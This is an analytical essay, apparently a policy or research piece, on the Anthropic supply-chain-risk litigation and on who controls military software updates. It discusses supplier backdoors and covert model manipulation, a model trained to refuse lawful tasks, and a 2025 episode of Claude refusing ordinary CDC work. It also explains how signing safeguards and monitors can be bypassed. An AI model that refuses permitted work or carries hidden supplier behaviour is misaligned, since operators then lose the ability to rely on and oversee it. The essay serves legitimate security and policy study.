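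The Pentagon required Anthropic to supply Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it. Anthropic's lawyers called this a contradiction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two orders may be consistent if the Pentagon's complaint was about contract terms. They are harder to reconcile with a belief that the company could switch Claude off during a war, because the Pentagon would have left the company able to do so for up to six months.

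### Reaching a model already in use

Michael put that belief at the center of his memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt the Pentagon had crossed its red lines. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The memorandum gave no technical explanation of how the company could do any of this.

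Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, describing how a model reaches a national security system. The company hands the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. If the Pentagon approves the model, staff install it, and from then on the company cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

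The installed model also cannot change on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it as a software company patches a program. To change it, the company has to train a new model, which goes through the same tests and completely replaces the old one. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but the monitor cannot intervene, and the company cannot see the scores.

By the summer the government's lawyers no longer defended the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. On August 27 Lin found it undisputed that the company had no such access, and treated the government's silence on the point as a concession. At this stage a court accepts a fact as undisputed if one side swears to it and the other offers no evidence against it. No independent engineer inspected the systems for Lin. But the Pentagon and its contractors ran those systems, had strong reason to look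 for a hidden connection, and reported none, so the company's account of its access is quite strong evidence.

The finding covers models inside national security systems. Ordinary customers use a commercial version with safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, which gives the company something like a switch. Whether a supplier can refuse in the middle of a task therefore depends on where the software runs and who can connect to it, and a buyer can settle both before signing a contract.

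Here Anthropic is the author and the Pentagon is close to being the custodian, because it decides when to install a new model. If Anthropic stopped supplying models, the installed one would keep working as before. A drone maker that signs its own firmware and sends it directly to the fleet would have far more power than Anthropic had. Lin made a similar comparison, writing that many suppliers of defense software could try to slip unwanted functions into their updates undetected.

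### Shaping the model before delivery

Anthropic influences how Claude behaves before anyone else receives it, by training the model to follow human values and intentions. Some of that training carries over to Claude Gov. In the summer of 2026, the government's lawyers shifted their case to focus on this influence. They argued that the company might change a model "preemptively and surreptitiously" before handing it over, so that it followed Anthropic's moral and policy views instead of the Pentagon's instructions.

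In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The refusals came from the model's general design, not from a decision by anyone at Anthropic to obstruct the agency. Agency staff noticed them because the work did not get done, and Anthropic and its partners then changed the setup so that the agency could use the model. The government's lawyers cited the episode repeatedly, but Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency suspected malice or disliked the way the company resolved it.

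The episode partly supports the Pentagon's worry, because it shows that a supplier's training choices can cause a refusal that no commander expects, and that the customer then depends on the supplier to fix it. But the danger is limited when a refusal appears in daily work, because people soon notice it. A refusal that appeared only in battle would be much worse, as would a backdoor.

Lin gave several reasons for thinking the risk too remote to justify the designation. The Pentagon tested each model on the kinds of task it meant to use the model for, and its lawyers offered no evidence that the tests would miss a change Anthropic had made. The Pentagon also announced an audit of its existing Anthropic software, but did not claim that the audit had found anything. It could decline to install future models. Lin had to decide only whether the government had offered any evidence against the tests.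 She did not have to decide how far anyone can rely on such tests, which is a difficult question.

She also found that the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Any company that trains a model, including the rivals the Pentagon was turning to, can shape it before delivery. Anthropic differed only in that officials said they could not trust it, and they cited its questions about military use, its refusal to accept the contract term and its statements to the press.

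### Can an open refusal be evidence of sabotage?

Suppose that one AI supplier in 1,000 would secretly alter a model to frustrate its military customer. If these saboteurs were ten times as likely as honest suppliers to quarrel openly with the Pentagon, an open quarrel would raise the chance that a supplier was a saboteur to about one in 100. But a supplier planning secret sabotage might prefer to sign whatever the Pentagon wanted and keep its trust. If saboteurs were only half as likely as honest suppliers to quarrel openly, a quarrel would lower the chance to about one in 2,000.

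Anthropic's conduct fits the second case better. It openly stated its objections and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin thought officials had not explained why they inferred, from a company's open insistence on its terms, that it would poison its models.

The open refusal is much better evidence of a less sinister possibility. A company that thinks Claude should not be used in autonomous weapons might well train it to decline such work, and might not regard this as sabotage. The result could be the same for a commander, since the model would stop in the middle of a lawful task. The two courts disagreed about whether the law applies to such a supplier.

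### The rulings of August and September

Lin applied the older of the two laws, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function into it, or otherwise subvert it. She read this as aimed at covert acts and held that open disagreement over a contract did not qualify. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had skipped required steps, such as considering less drastic measures. She did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers.

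Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April the government discussed working with the company on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the designation, disagreed the next day. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that judges may review national security claims, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That objection applies even if the supplier has no switch and no plan to deceive anyone, because a commander who relies on a model needs to know in advance that it will do the work.

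The D.C. Circuit took a similar view. It had already refused on April 8 to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a limited financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

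On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that officials "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). They feared that Claude would then fail to perform tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and covered by its contract. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes a further passage about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

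Both passages describe a model that stops working, not one that attacks the wrong target or obeys someone else. The majority was therefore worried about a veto, though one that the supplier would exercise while designing the model. Michael's memorandum had gone further, warning of backdoors and of some "disastrous action" that would endanger soldiers. The narrower fear in the quoted passages is more plausible.

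The majority did not need to find a plan to deceive to reach this result because it applied a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That act refers to "any person" rather than "an adversary", and it covers those who may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny its use. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, the judges took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, only what a supplier does to the product matters, regardless of its motives.

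Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing from the act's wording and legislative history that lawmakers were concerned with hostile people who act by deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a certain risk, not just a possible one, as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits on its product that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. The Clearinghouse's case summary reverses her position, reporting that she argued Anthropic did fall within the act's definition. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) and CCIA both report that she found no authority for the designation in the act.

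Henderson's condition that the contractor be "able" to enforce its limits matters because Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy on a deployed model. The majority's theory therefore also requires the company to build the policy into its next model. Anthropic had the skill to do that. Whether it would have done so against the terms of a contract depends on its intentions, and the majority left that judgment largely to the secretary.

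The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation because of the order of events, in an argument that Reason reproduces. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and Amodei had published a long essay in January calling for safeguards on AI weapons, yet the Pentagon kept negotiating. Officials acted only after the company refused the contract term. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same events. She wrote that the company's restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble, and that the threat of a designation came only after the quarrel became public.

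This reasoning is in some tension with the fear of a manipulated design, because Anthropic would have kept the same ability to shape its models if it had accepted "all lawful uses" on February 27. Lin noticed that the government's lawyers had themselves described the risk as existing regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. A defender of the ruling could reply that a supplier that accepts a term is more likely to honor it than one that has publicly refused it on principle. That is a reasonable point about open refusals, but a signed contract doesn't protect against a supplier that intends to cheat.

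### Where the case stands

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling, and that the record of Congress's discussions points to different threats. A week later, seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request. They argued that the ruling sets the rule nationwide because Congress gave this court exclusive authority over such designations (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

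Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Morse expects the full court to rehear Anthropic's case too. The case was still open in November. In the meantime, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defense work.

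If the ruling stands, a supplier that openly limits its product may be treated the same as one that sabotages it. Some suppliers would drop their limits, as the Pentagon wants. Others might build cautious models without saying so, and the Pentagon would know less about what it was buying. The White House memorandum of June 2026 partly avoids this problem because it restricts changes made without the government's knowledge and approval, and a company that discloses a limit has at least informed the government.

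### The F-35 and its updates

The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and some contractors had already begun to look for other AI models. An air force, by contrast, expects to fly a fighter jet for decades. About 20 countries have bought or ordered the F-35, built by the American company Lockheed Martin, and most rely on the United States for its software, many of its spare parts and its mission data. Mission data files describe the radars and other signals the aircraft may meet, so that its computers can identify threats and help the pilot avoid them. Laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida prepare most of these files, in some cases with staff from the partner countries.

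In March 2025 the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing for Ukraine, and politicians in several European countries asked whether it could also ground their F-35s with a hidden "kill switch". The Pentagon's F-35 Joint Program Office said that no kill switch existed. Belgium's chief of defense, General Frederik Vansina, saw no sign of one and pointed out that the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. The Swiss defense ministry also denied that anyone could block the jets remotely, and said Switzerland would need nobody's consent to use them in its own defense.

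These denials came from the seller and from buyers who had to justify an expensive purchase. Most buyers could not check them by reading the source code, because the United States had told its partners in 2009 that it would not share it. Still, a kill switch would be against the seller's interests. If any customer discovered it, or the United States used it, other customers would have a strong reason to buy elsewhere, and the seller would lose influence that it can exercise more quietly through updates and spare parts.

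The denials also covered only the power to reach a deployed aircraft. Nobody disputed that American offices write the software and the mission data, or that they can deliver these late or not at all. In an interview with the broadcaster BNR in February 2026, Gijs Tuinman, then the Dutch state secretary for defense, argued that the partners depend on one another and that an F-35 without further updates would still be better than other fighters. He added that it was possible to "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, which would mean installing software its maker had not approved.

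Tuinman did not explain how an F-35 could be jailbroken. If the aircraft checks signatures in the usual way, a jailbreak would defeat the check and so remove the signer's veto. The air force would still have to write new software without the source code, test it on an aircraft whose flight controls depend on software, and collect its own intelligence on enemy radars. Like a drone's target library, mission data would probably be easier to replace than flight software. Israel is better prepared for this than most operators because it negotiated the right to fit its own electronic systems to its F-35s.

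Losing updates would weaken the F-35 gradually. If an enemy changed 2% of its radars each month in ways that the old mission data could not recognize, the aircraft would still identify about 78% of them after one year, 62% after two years and 48% after three. The effect on a mission is larger, because a pilot may meet several radars. If a flight passes five, the chance of meeting at least one that the aircraft cannot identify is about 10% after one month and 70% after a year. The 2% rate is invented. It would be too high in peacetime and might be far too low in a war, when both sides change their equipment to surprise each other.

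The aircraft would also miss improvements that other air forces received. From July 2023 to July 2024, the Pentagon refused to accept new F-35s because the software for their upgraded computers was not ready. It then accepted them with a reduced version meant for training. Nobody had withheld the software on purpose, but the delay shows how much of a modern fighter's value depends on software delivered after the aircraft is built.

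Tuinman's claim therefore holds for a short war but is weak for a long dispute. A partner that lost American support on the first day of a conflict would still have an excellent aircraft for some weeks, as long as spare parts lasted. The supplier's refusal is like a custodian's refusal to sign a repair: the weapon stays usable but gets worse. It gives the United States a veto over what the aircraft will be able to do in a few years, but hardly any over whether it can fly tomorrow.

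The people who write the mission data might also have a narrow form of directive power. If they left out a certain radar or labeled it harmless, pilots would fly closer to it than they should. The pilot would still choose the target and when to fire, so the data writers could not take over the aircraft, but they could influence where the aircraft was safe to use. No public evidence suggests that anyone has done this to a partner. An allied laboratory that tested the files against its own recordings of the radar would have some chance of finding the omission.

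### Why the absence of sabotage proves little

No supplier is known to have used any of these powers in either dispute. Lin wrote that the government had identified no basis for believing that Anthropic had tried to interfere with military operations or planned to. That is reassuring about the company's past conduct, but it is limited evidence about its willingness to interfere. Anthropic could not have switched off the models in Pentagon systems, so their continued operation does not show restraint. Only the models it trained after the dispute began could show that.

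Two disputes are also too few to show how suppliers usually behave. Even if suppliers used their power in half of such disputes, there would be a one in four chance that they used it in neither of these two. The American government has reasons not to use this power over the F-35, since it wants allies to fly the aircraft alongside its own and to buy more of them.

A quiet refusal might also go unrecognized. If Eglin's laboratories sent a partner its mission data three months late, they could blame a backlog, and that might be true. The partner could not tell a shortage of engineers from a deliberate delay without knowing how long other customers, and above all the US Air Force's own squadrons, had waited.

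## Can signing authority be restricted to a veto?

An American laboratory that sends mission data late can only let a partner's F-35 become less effective, but an office that signs files for an army's drones might be able to give them new targets overnight. The army could build the drones with a stricter rule for accepting files, and that choice would determine whether the office could direct them or only refuse to sign files.

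### Requiring two signatures

One option is to require a countersignature. The author signs a file with one key, and the custodian signs the same file with another. If H(m) is the hash of the file m, the drone installs m only if

V(A, H(m), a) = 1 and V(C, H(m), c) = 1.

Here A and C are the public keys of the author and the custodian, and a and c are their signatures. V is the check a device runs on a signature, and it returns 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if not.

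A custodian acting alone can make a valid c for any file but cannot make a valid a, so the first condition fails for every file the author has not signed. The custodian can keep a file off the drones by withholding a signature, but cannot install one that the author has not signed. The author also has a veto over updates and cannot install anything alone either. The two together, or a thief with both keys, can install any program the hardware can run.

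Moore, Kuppusamy and Cappos (2023), in *Artemis*, built a general version of this rule for ordinary software. In their example, a computer installs a package only if its developer, Bob, and at least three members of a testing team have signed the same hash. A thief with Bob's key could sign a malicious package, but its hash would not match the one the testers signed, so the computer would not install it. The thief would also need the keys of three testers. The researchers have added the rule to software-update systems that companies already use.

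They also compared their design with a catalogue of past attacks, 29 of which targeted update or distribution systems. They judged that requiring agreement between at least two roles and two repositories would have prevented all 29. They analyzed their own design only on paper, and they left out attacks that alter software before the developer uploads it. In an attack like the one on SolarWinds, the author would unknowingly sign the altered file, and a custodian who checked only for the author's signature would countersign it.

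Even a custodian who can only countersign may have some choice about what the drones do. If a manufacturer signs ten versions of a target library so that the army can test them, the custodian can approve any one of the ten, or none. If the manufacturer separately signs new versions of the flight software, targeting software and target library, the custodian can approve any combination of them, which gives eight outcomes, including some that nobody has tested together. The manufacturer can remove most of this choice by using a different key for test versions and by signing a single hash that covers all the files in a release.

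In an emergency, both offices must sign a repair. If each can sign within an hour 95% of the time, both can do so only about 90% of the time. The delay could be longer if the author is a company in a dispute with the army, because the company could then block every repair.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) aims to help companies that develop advanced AI protect their models against the most capable foreign intelligence services. It adopts a related control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called dual authorization, under which two authorized people must approve certain commands. For operations on model weights, the draft also requires at least one of the two to be a custodian with the highest of its five clearance levels.

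Unlike a countersignature, this control does not separate authors from custodians. The draft requires at least one of the two people to be a custodian but does not prohibit the other from being one too, so two custodians could apparently approve an operation together. If the operation were loading new weights, the pair would have directive power over the model.

NIST suggests rotating the people who perform dual authorization to reduce the risk that they conspire. Suppose two of ten authorized people are already conspiring. If the ten work in five fixed pairs, the conspirators have a 1 in 9 chance of being partners. If a supervisor draws a new pair for each operation, the conspirators will serve together about once in 45 operations, with a 64% chance of doing so at least once in the first 45. Rotation therefore helps against partners who might corrupt each other over time, but makes an existing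 conspiracy more likely to get an opportunity. NIST also advises organizations to consider the risk of dual authorization where public safety may depend on an immediate response.

### Why equal signers can do both

Sharing signing authority among several people protects against the theft of one key. *A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection* (2026) found a leaked signing key for CarLife, a Baidu program for car dashboard screens that is installed on more than 1,100 models from 99 manufacturers. The researchers concluded that someone with the key could make a fake version that blacked out the screen or filled it with advertisements. If the cars had required signatures from two of three separate keys, the leaked key would have been useless without another.

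In a threshold scheme, any k of n key holders can sign a file. It takes n − k + 1 refusals to block a signature, as with the missile crews.

| Scheme | Holders needed to sign | Holders needed to block | Groups that can block but not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | None |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | None |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | Any 3 or 4 holders |
| n of n | n | 1 | Any group smaller than n |

In 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 schemes, any group large enough to block a file is also large enough to sign one of its own. In a 5-of-7 scheme, three or four holders can block a file but cannot install one, though they gain directive power if enough of the others join them. Each holder has a veto only when all holders must sign, and that arrangement is unreliable. If each holder is out of reach 10% of the time, a 7-of-7 scheme fails to produce a real signature 52% of the time, compared with 2.6% for 5-of-7.

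Requiring k of n signatures cannot separate the power to propose from the power to refuse, whatever k and n are, because all the keys have the same effect. The drone checks only the number of signatures, not whether the signers wrote the file themselves or received it from its author. Adding more equal signers spreads directive power among more people but does not remove it.

The army can combine a threshold with a countersignature, so that a file needs the author's signature and those of any two of three custodians. Any two custodians can block a file by refusing to sign, but the absence of one causes no delay. Even all three cannot install a file that the author has not signed. Bob and his testers are an example of this arrangement.

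The holders of a threshold key can also combine their shares to make a single ordinary signature, which suits a small drone that can check only one. But in most such schemes the signature does not show who took part, so an investigator would need a separate record to learn which holders approved a hostile file.

A signing threshold adds protection only if the keys are kept in different places. Guidance from the developers of Uptane, an update system for cars, notes that several keys on the same online server are no safer than one, because an intruder who controls the server can use them all. For the most important keys, it suggests requiring signatures from five of eight administrators, who keep their keys offline.

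### Approving software and assigning it

Many small computers control a modern car's brakes, locks and other parts. *zk-ScalHard* (2026) describes Uptane as the current industry standard for updating these computers over the air, and Moore and colleagues report that it secures updates for millions of cars. Uptane divides the work between two repositories, servers that publish signed lists.

The Image repository lists the approved files, and every car receives the same list. People sign the list with offline keys and change it perhaps once or twice a month. The Director repository is an automated server with a database of the computers in each car. When a car connects, the Director signs an instruction specifying which file each computer should install.

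Under the current Uptane standard, the car's main computer then installs a file only if the Director's instruction and the Image list agree on the file's length and hash. If the manufacturer uses them, the type of hardware the file is for and its release counter, a number that goes up with each version, must also match.

Someone who held only the Director's keys could not make the main computer install a new program, because no hash for that program would appear in the Image list. But they could still choose among the approved files. They could withhold an update from particular cars, or give one computer a version that does not work with the software on another, because by default only the Director checks compatibility. They could also send cars any older version still on the list if the manufacturer used no release counters.

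Uptane's guidance recommends deleting obsolete files from the list to prevent this. But some cars have to install an intermediate version before the latest one, and they can't update to the latest version if the manufacturer has deleted the intermediate one.

A greater weakness is that some computers in a car are too slow to check both lists, so they check only the Director's signature. Someone with the Director's key and a way to send messages on the car's internal network could install any program on those computers. A drone with a cheap motor controller might have the same weakness.

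Suppose an army used this design for its target libraries. Its lawyers approve one library for open desert, containing trucks, armored cars and rocket launchers, and another for use near towns, containing only rocket launchers. The holder of the Director's keys could not write a third library, but could load the desert library onto drones that fly near towns. The drones would then attack trucks there, although every file on them had been approved. The holder would therefore have directive power, limited to choosing among approved libraries. The army could remove this power by writing the permitted area into each library before signing, so that a drone with the wrong library would not attack.

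Someone with only the Image keys could approve a hostile file but could not order any car to install it. This protects the cars only if whoever runs the Director examines new files before assigning them. An automated Director that always chose the newest approved file would deliver the hostile one. Uptane's guidance treats theft of the Image keys as the more serious case because attackers could use them to get malicious software past every check.

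Because authority is divided, the Director can stop offering a faulty version at once, without waiting for the people who hold the offline keys, although releasing a new repair does require them. If thieves take the Director's keys, the manufacturer can replace them, but the guidance recommends that owners bring their cars to a dealer for inspection, partly because the slowest computers cannot safely receive the new keys over the air.

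The computers in each car also sign reports of the software they are running. *zk-ScalHard* notes that the Director has to check 100 signatures each time a car with 100 computers connects, and proposes combining them into one proof. Similar reports would help an army find which drones had the wrong library. But the reports go to the Director, so the army would need to send copies to an office that cannot assign files.

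An earlier version of the Uptane standard mentions military ground vehicles and autonomous aircraft as possible future uses, but the vehicles known to use the system are civilian.

### A key that can only forbid

Another way to limit a custodian is to let them reject files but not approve any. Most personal computers have such a mechanism, UEFI Secure Boot, which checks the programs that run when the computer starts. The computer keeps a list of allowed signers and programs and a list of forbidden ones, and will not run a program on the forbidden list even if it is also on the allowed one.

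A drone built this way would install a file m only if the author's signature was valid and H(m) was not in F, the forbidden list. A custodian whose key could only add entries to F would have just a veto, at least over new files. But on a personal computer, the key that authorizes changes to the forbidden list also authorizes changes to the allowed list, so its holder can permit files as well as forbid them. Holders of Uptane's most important keys can likewise revoke other keys and appoint replacements. To limit a custodian to a veto, an army would need a separate key for the forbidden list, and drones that rejected any new list missing an old entry.

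With a forbidden list, the drones accept everything the author signs unless the custodian acts, whereas a countersignature keeps new files out until the custodian approves them. The list makes repairs faster in an emergency, but the custodian must notice a bad file and get word to the drones in time. An enemy who jams the radio link, or a courier who loses a memory stick, can stop the custodian's refusal from arriving.

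Forbidding a file can also change what a weapon does if the weapon falls back to an older version. Suppose a drone stores three versions of its targeting software and runs the newest one that is not forbidden. Version 3 fixed a fault that made drones mistake farm vehicles for rocket launchers. Version 2 still has that fault, and version 1 dates from before the army raised the certainty required for an attack from 60% to 95%.

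If the custodian forbids version 3, the farm vehicle fault returns. If the custodian forbids versions 2 and 3, the lower threshold returns too. Forbidding all three stops the drones. Counting the option of forbidding nothing, the custodian can choose among four behaviors without writing any software.

If a counter prevents the drone from running older versions, the custodian can no longer choose among them, but forbidding the current version then grounds the drone. The author could instead mark one older version as a safe fallback. The custodian would then choose among the current version, the fallback and grounding the fleet, and everyone would know in advance what the fallback does.

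### Publishing every signature

A transparency log is a list of signatures that its operator can add to, but nobody can secretly remove entries. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains. Changing an old entry would change that final value. Proving that a signature is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A soldier could carry the proof on the same memory stick as the signed file, so a drone could check it without a radio link.

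If drones required this proof, a signer could no longer install a file secretly. The signer could still publish a hostile file's signature in the log and install the file, and would be caught only if someone watching the log noticed an entry that nobody could explain. Moore and colleagues estimated that Sigstore, a project that records software signatures in a log, would have allowed a secure recovery from 22 of the 29 past attacks but would have prevented only two.

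Armies have reasons not to publish what they sign, and secrecy can weaken a log. *Speranza* (2023) describes a signing system that hides the identities of software developers. Observers could still detect an attacker who took over its repository and altered the record of who may sign for a package. But the system is less secure than Sigstore against a compromised certificate authority, the body that vouches for signers' identities, because hiding identities removes some of the information observers would use to detect misuse. An army could show its log only to a few inspectors outside the signing office. They would have to confirm that the drones were relying on the same log they were reading, because the operator could keep two.

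A waiting period would give the inspectors a veto. Suppose drones install a file only after it has been in the log for 24 hours, so that an inspector whose key can only block files has that day to object. Delaying the repair of the farm vehicle fault by a day would result in one-eighth of a wrong attack on average. Delaying an update that lets the drones recognize a new enemy decoy during a battle could do much more harm.

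Reproducible builds help detect whether someone altered a program while a computer was turning its source code into a finished file. In a reproducible build, anyone who starts with the same source code and tools gets exactly the same file, so a second office can build the program independently and compare the hashes. This would probably have exposed the altered SolarWinds release before the company signed it, because the intruders had left the stored source code unchanged. The check does not detect a hostile instruction that an author puts in the source code.

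This method does not suit a drone's neural network weights, its target library or its list of commanders. Training a neural network twice usually gives slightly different weights, because many processors add up rounded numbers in an order that varies from run to run. Target libraries and lists of commanders have no separate source, so rebuilding them shows only that the copies match, and somebody still has to read them to check what they contain.

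### When the custodian does nothing

The table compares what happens under each design if the custodian does not respond, assuming that nothing on the drone expires.

| Design | If the custodian does nothing | Cost in an emergency | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countersignature | The drone keeps its present software | A repair needs both offices | Ordinary software updates |
| Threshold | Others can sign if k of them remain | Someone must reach k holders | Important keys in update systems |
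| Separate approval and assignment | The drone keeps its present software | A faulty version is quick to withdraw, but a new one needs the offline keys | Cars |
| Key that can only forbid | The drone installs whatever the author signs | None for repairs, but a refusal may arrive late | Personal computers, where the same key can also allow programs |
| Transparency log | The drone installs any logged file | Small, unless there is a waiting period | Ordinary software |

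None of these designs stops a drone from using the software it already has, though approvals that expire can. Uptane's lists expire, the Director's after about a day and those naming the most important keys after about a year, but an expired list only stops a car from installing updates. The guidance says a car should still start with its existing software, which is sensible because a car that refused to start after a day without a signal would strand its driver.

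An army might want the opposite for a weapon. If permission to attack expires, as it did under the weekly limits in the example of 1,000 drones, a custodian can stop the whole fleet by not renewing it. The right length for the approval depends on how often drones connect. If each connects at random, once every three days on average, a one-day approval would leave about 720 of 1,000 drones without permission at any moment, even if the custodian always renewed it. A seven-day approval would leave about 100 without permission, and a fourteen-day approval about 9. But with a fourteen-day approval, a custodian who wanted to stop the drones would have to wait up to two weeks for the last permission to expire.

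Expiry can also give the custodian more than a veto. A custodian who renews each drone separately can favor one of two rival generals, as a custodian of nuclear codes can. A single renewal that covers the whole fleet prevents this, but then any refusal applies to every drone.

The drone also needs the correct date. If someone can set its clock forward, every approval looks expired, and if they can set it back, old approvals look current. Uptane's guidance advises against taking the time from GPS, because attackers can imitate the civilian signals. Computers that follow Uptane also reject any time earlier than one they have already verified, which limits attempts to set the clock back but not attempts to set it forward.

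### Asking permission to attack

The designs so far control which software a drone installs. Another approach checks each attack just before the drone makes it, whatever software the drone is running. Burak Oktenli, who researches the control of autonomous systems, proposes this in a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute. A mechanism outside the AI model, preferably tied to hardware the model cannot control, would decide whether the drone may act. Before a serious action, the drone would wait for a limited time and abort if it had not received the required authority.

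Less serious actions would need less approval. A drone might reposition itself or collect more sensor data on its own, but need a person's explicit permission to attack near protected civilian buildings. A signer who installed hostile targeting software would therefore still need someone to approve the most dangerous attacks. Under Oktenli's proposal, those attacks would not go ahead if the operator did nothing, whereas an operator supervising today's autonomous weapons has to intervene in time to stop an attack.

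If requests are blocked unless the operator answers, poor links will block many justified ones. Suppose the link works 70% of the time and, when it works, the operator answers within the time limit 80% of the time. Only 56% of justified requests would receive an answer in time. An enemy could also block requests by jamming the link, just as the operator can by refusing them.

In another article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argues that giving a drone full permission on bad information does not defeat jamming, and that a drone which has lost permission to attack should still be able to navigate, follow a target and relay data. Some attacks might also go ahead if several independent sensors on the drone agreed. These measures reduce the enemy's advantage from jamming, but targets that require outside confirmation would still be safer while the jamming lasted.

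He also proposes that a drone lose permission immediately when its information gets worse, but regain it slowly. In an invented example, a jammed drone's sensors give a false "all clear" in one second out of ten. If one clear reading restores permission, the drone will regain it after about ten seconds on average. If it needs five in a row, and the readings are independent, it will take about 31 hours on average. Once the jamming has ended and 95% of readings are clear, the five-reading rule delays the drone by only about six seconds. An enemy who could imitate a clear signal for five seconds would still defeat the rule.

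The most useful part of the proposal for signing authority is that each permission would apply only to the model version it was given for. If a signer replaced the model, a commander would have to give a new permission, and might ask why the version had changed.

These are proposals for weapons, as are the rule-checking chip and signed mission plans of Blycha and colleagues. Existing US policy contains part of the idea. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits should end it or seek further input from an operator. The directive does not specify which mechanism should enforce this or who should hold its keys.

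### Who writes the device's rules

The drone enforces every restriction described here, and whoever signs its firmware can change those restrictions. If only the author signs the firmware, the author can remove the custodian's veto. If only the custodian signs it, the custodian can remove the need for the author's signature and gain directive power over the drone.

One remedy is to require the same signatures for changing the rule as for installing a file. In Uptane, a new list of the most important keys must be signed by enough holders on the old list and enough on the new one, so a newcomer cannot appoint themselves. But if the requirement is five of eight, any five holders can remove the other three. A custodian keeps a veto only if every change to the rule requires that custodian's signature.

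That protects the custodian's veto at the risk of losing the ability to update the drones. If each of two offices has a 1% chance per year of permanently losing its key, there is a 33% chance that at least one will do so within 20 years, after which nobody can update the drones or change the rule. Backup copies make this less likely but give thieves more keys to steal. A recovery key solves the problem, but its holder can then rewrite the rule.

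Fixing keys in the hardware moves the final say to the manufacturer. Thiergart and colleagues want the chips that run protected AI models to accept only firmware signed by the chip's manufacturer. The chips would check the signatures with keys built in at the factory. They warn in their draft that anyone able to alter a chip during manufacturing could bypass every other safeguard. An army that bought drones protected this way would rely on the manufacturer not to misuse its key, and on the factory's security.

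The army could instead keep control of the list of trusted keys itself. In a design by Moore and colleagues, whoever configures a computer can specify which developers' keys it will trust, and this list overrides the one published by the software repository. This prevents a malicious repository from adding a developer, but it also prevents an honest repository from withdrawing a stolen key from computers that have their own lists. In an army, the depot that configures the drones would have the final say over which keys they trust.

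None of these arrangements fully binds an army that possesses the drones, because its technicians can open them and replace the chips. If each replacement takes two hours, 20 technicians working ten hours a day could convert 1,000 drones in ten days. That is too slow for an officer attempting a coup in an afternoon, but a head of state could order the work months in advance and disguise it as maintenance.

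## Can the person who approves the software know what it will do?

A custodian who must countersign an author's files can keep them off the drones, but has to work out which ones to refuse. Refusing a tenth of all files at random would let through nine in ten hostile files and delay a tenth of the repairs. A custodian who signs everything leaves the author free to direct the weapons. How well the veto protects an army therefore depends on how well a reviewer can find hostile changes in software that somebody else made.

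### Hidden behaviour behind clean source code

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into the instructions that a machine runs. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), a lecture by Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explains how the compiled program can contain malicious instructions even when its source code has none.

Compilers are often written in the language they compile, and each version compiles the next. A compiled compiler can therefore contain things that no longer appear in its source. Thompson's harmless example is a new symbol for the vertical tab, a control character whose numerical code is 11. The programmer first defines the symbol as 11 in the compiler's source and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with the symbol itself, because the compiled compiler already contains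 the number.

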